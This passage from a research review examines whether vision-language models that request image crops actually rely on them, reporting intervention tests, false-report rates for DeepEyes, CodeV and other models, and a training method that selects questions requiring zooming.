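DeepEyes did as well with wrong crops as with real ones. The last three models often detected that the crop didn't match their request and kept requesting crops until they reached the limit, so they were clearly processing what the crops showed. But their drop in accuracy with wrong crops overstates how much evidence the real crops had supplied, since all three answered correctly more than 80% of the time without any crops. When Wang and colleagues forced the runs that reached the limit to end with an answer, accuracy partly recovered but stayed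 well below normal.

For a finer measurement, they stopped the model just after a crop arrived and made it choose among the answer options at once. Let $g$ be the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. The value of a crop is

$$\text{gain} = g_{\text{real crop}} - g_{\text{wrong crop}}$$

The model's preceding text was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the content of the crop. The method also shows that a test can hold generated text fixed in a long chain of reasoning.

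For DeepEyes, $g$ rose by 0.41 after a real crop and by 0.36 after an irrelevant one, so most of the apparent benefit of zooming in did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average gain was 0.20. In 64% of its requests, the model already gave the correct answer a very high probability, and the crop added nothing. In the others, the average gain was 0.55. The same model can therefore rely heavily on a region for one question and hardly at all for another, even when both boxes are equally correct.

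### Do correct regions go with reliance on them?

CodeV is a good test of this question because its training rewarded it for zooming in on the right region. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop that each model requested with either a crop centred on the object in question or a random one without it. They then checked whether the model reported the object in its next step. The human annotation is used in a new way here, to choose the crops rather than to grade the model's boxes.

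| Model | Denied an object that was in the crop | Reported an object that was not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTWI (the paper's model) | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes answered that the object was present almost regardless of what the crop showed, while CodeV usually answered that it was absent. CodeV was nearly as inaccurate on crops it had chosen itself, missing the object in 84.1% of those that contained it. Rewarding CodeV for correct boxes evidently had not taught it to recognize what was inside them.

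Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to training questions that a model can answer without zooming in. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3% during the run, while its false reports rose from 51.7% to 100%. To train FaithTWI, they kept only questions that the current model answered more accurately when given the correct crop, and updated the selection as the model improved. They did not reward the position of the box. The model's accuracy on $V^*$ rose from 78.5% to 90.1%, and its reports mostly matched its crops.

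An accurate report doesn't prove that the model relied on the crop, because it could describe the crop correctly and then answer from the whole photograph. A false report is stronger evidence, since it shows that the model didn't take its description from the crop.

Across these studies, whether a model chose the correct region was only loosely related to whether it relied on that region. CodeV drew good boxes but misread their contents. Liu and colleagues' model produced much better crops than its predecessor but relied on them only slightly more. Qwen3-VL-8B relied on its crops when its confidence in the answer was low. These are all fairly small open models, and the figures may differ for commercial systems. Wang and colleagues could not run their most detailed test on those systems, which don't give researchers the necessary access.

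*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) reverses the usual order by using interventions to create the annotations. The method alters a region of a photograph and keeps that region as a label only if the change lowers two models' confidence in their answers by more than a set amount. It produced 2,019 labels from 5,000 questions. The paper contrasts these with boxes from VisCoT and two other models, which look plausible but have not passed such a test. The labels record which regions affected the two models' confidence, but a third model may answer the same question from another part of the photograph.
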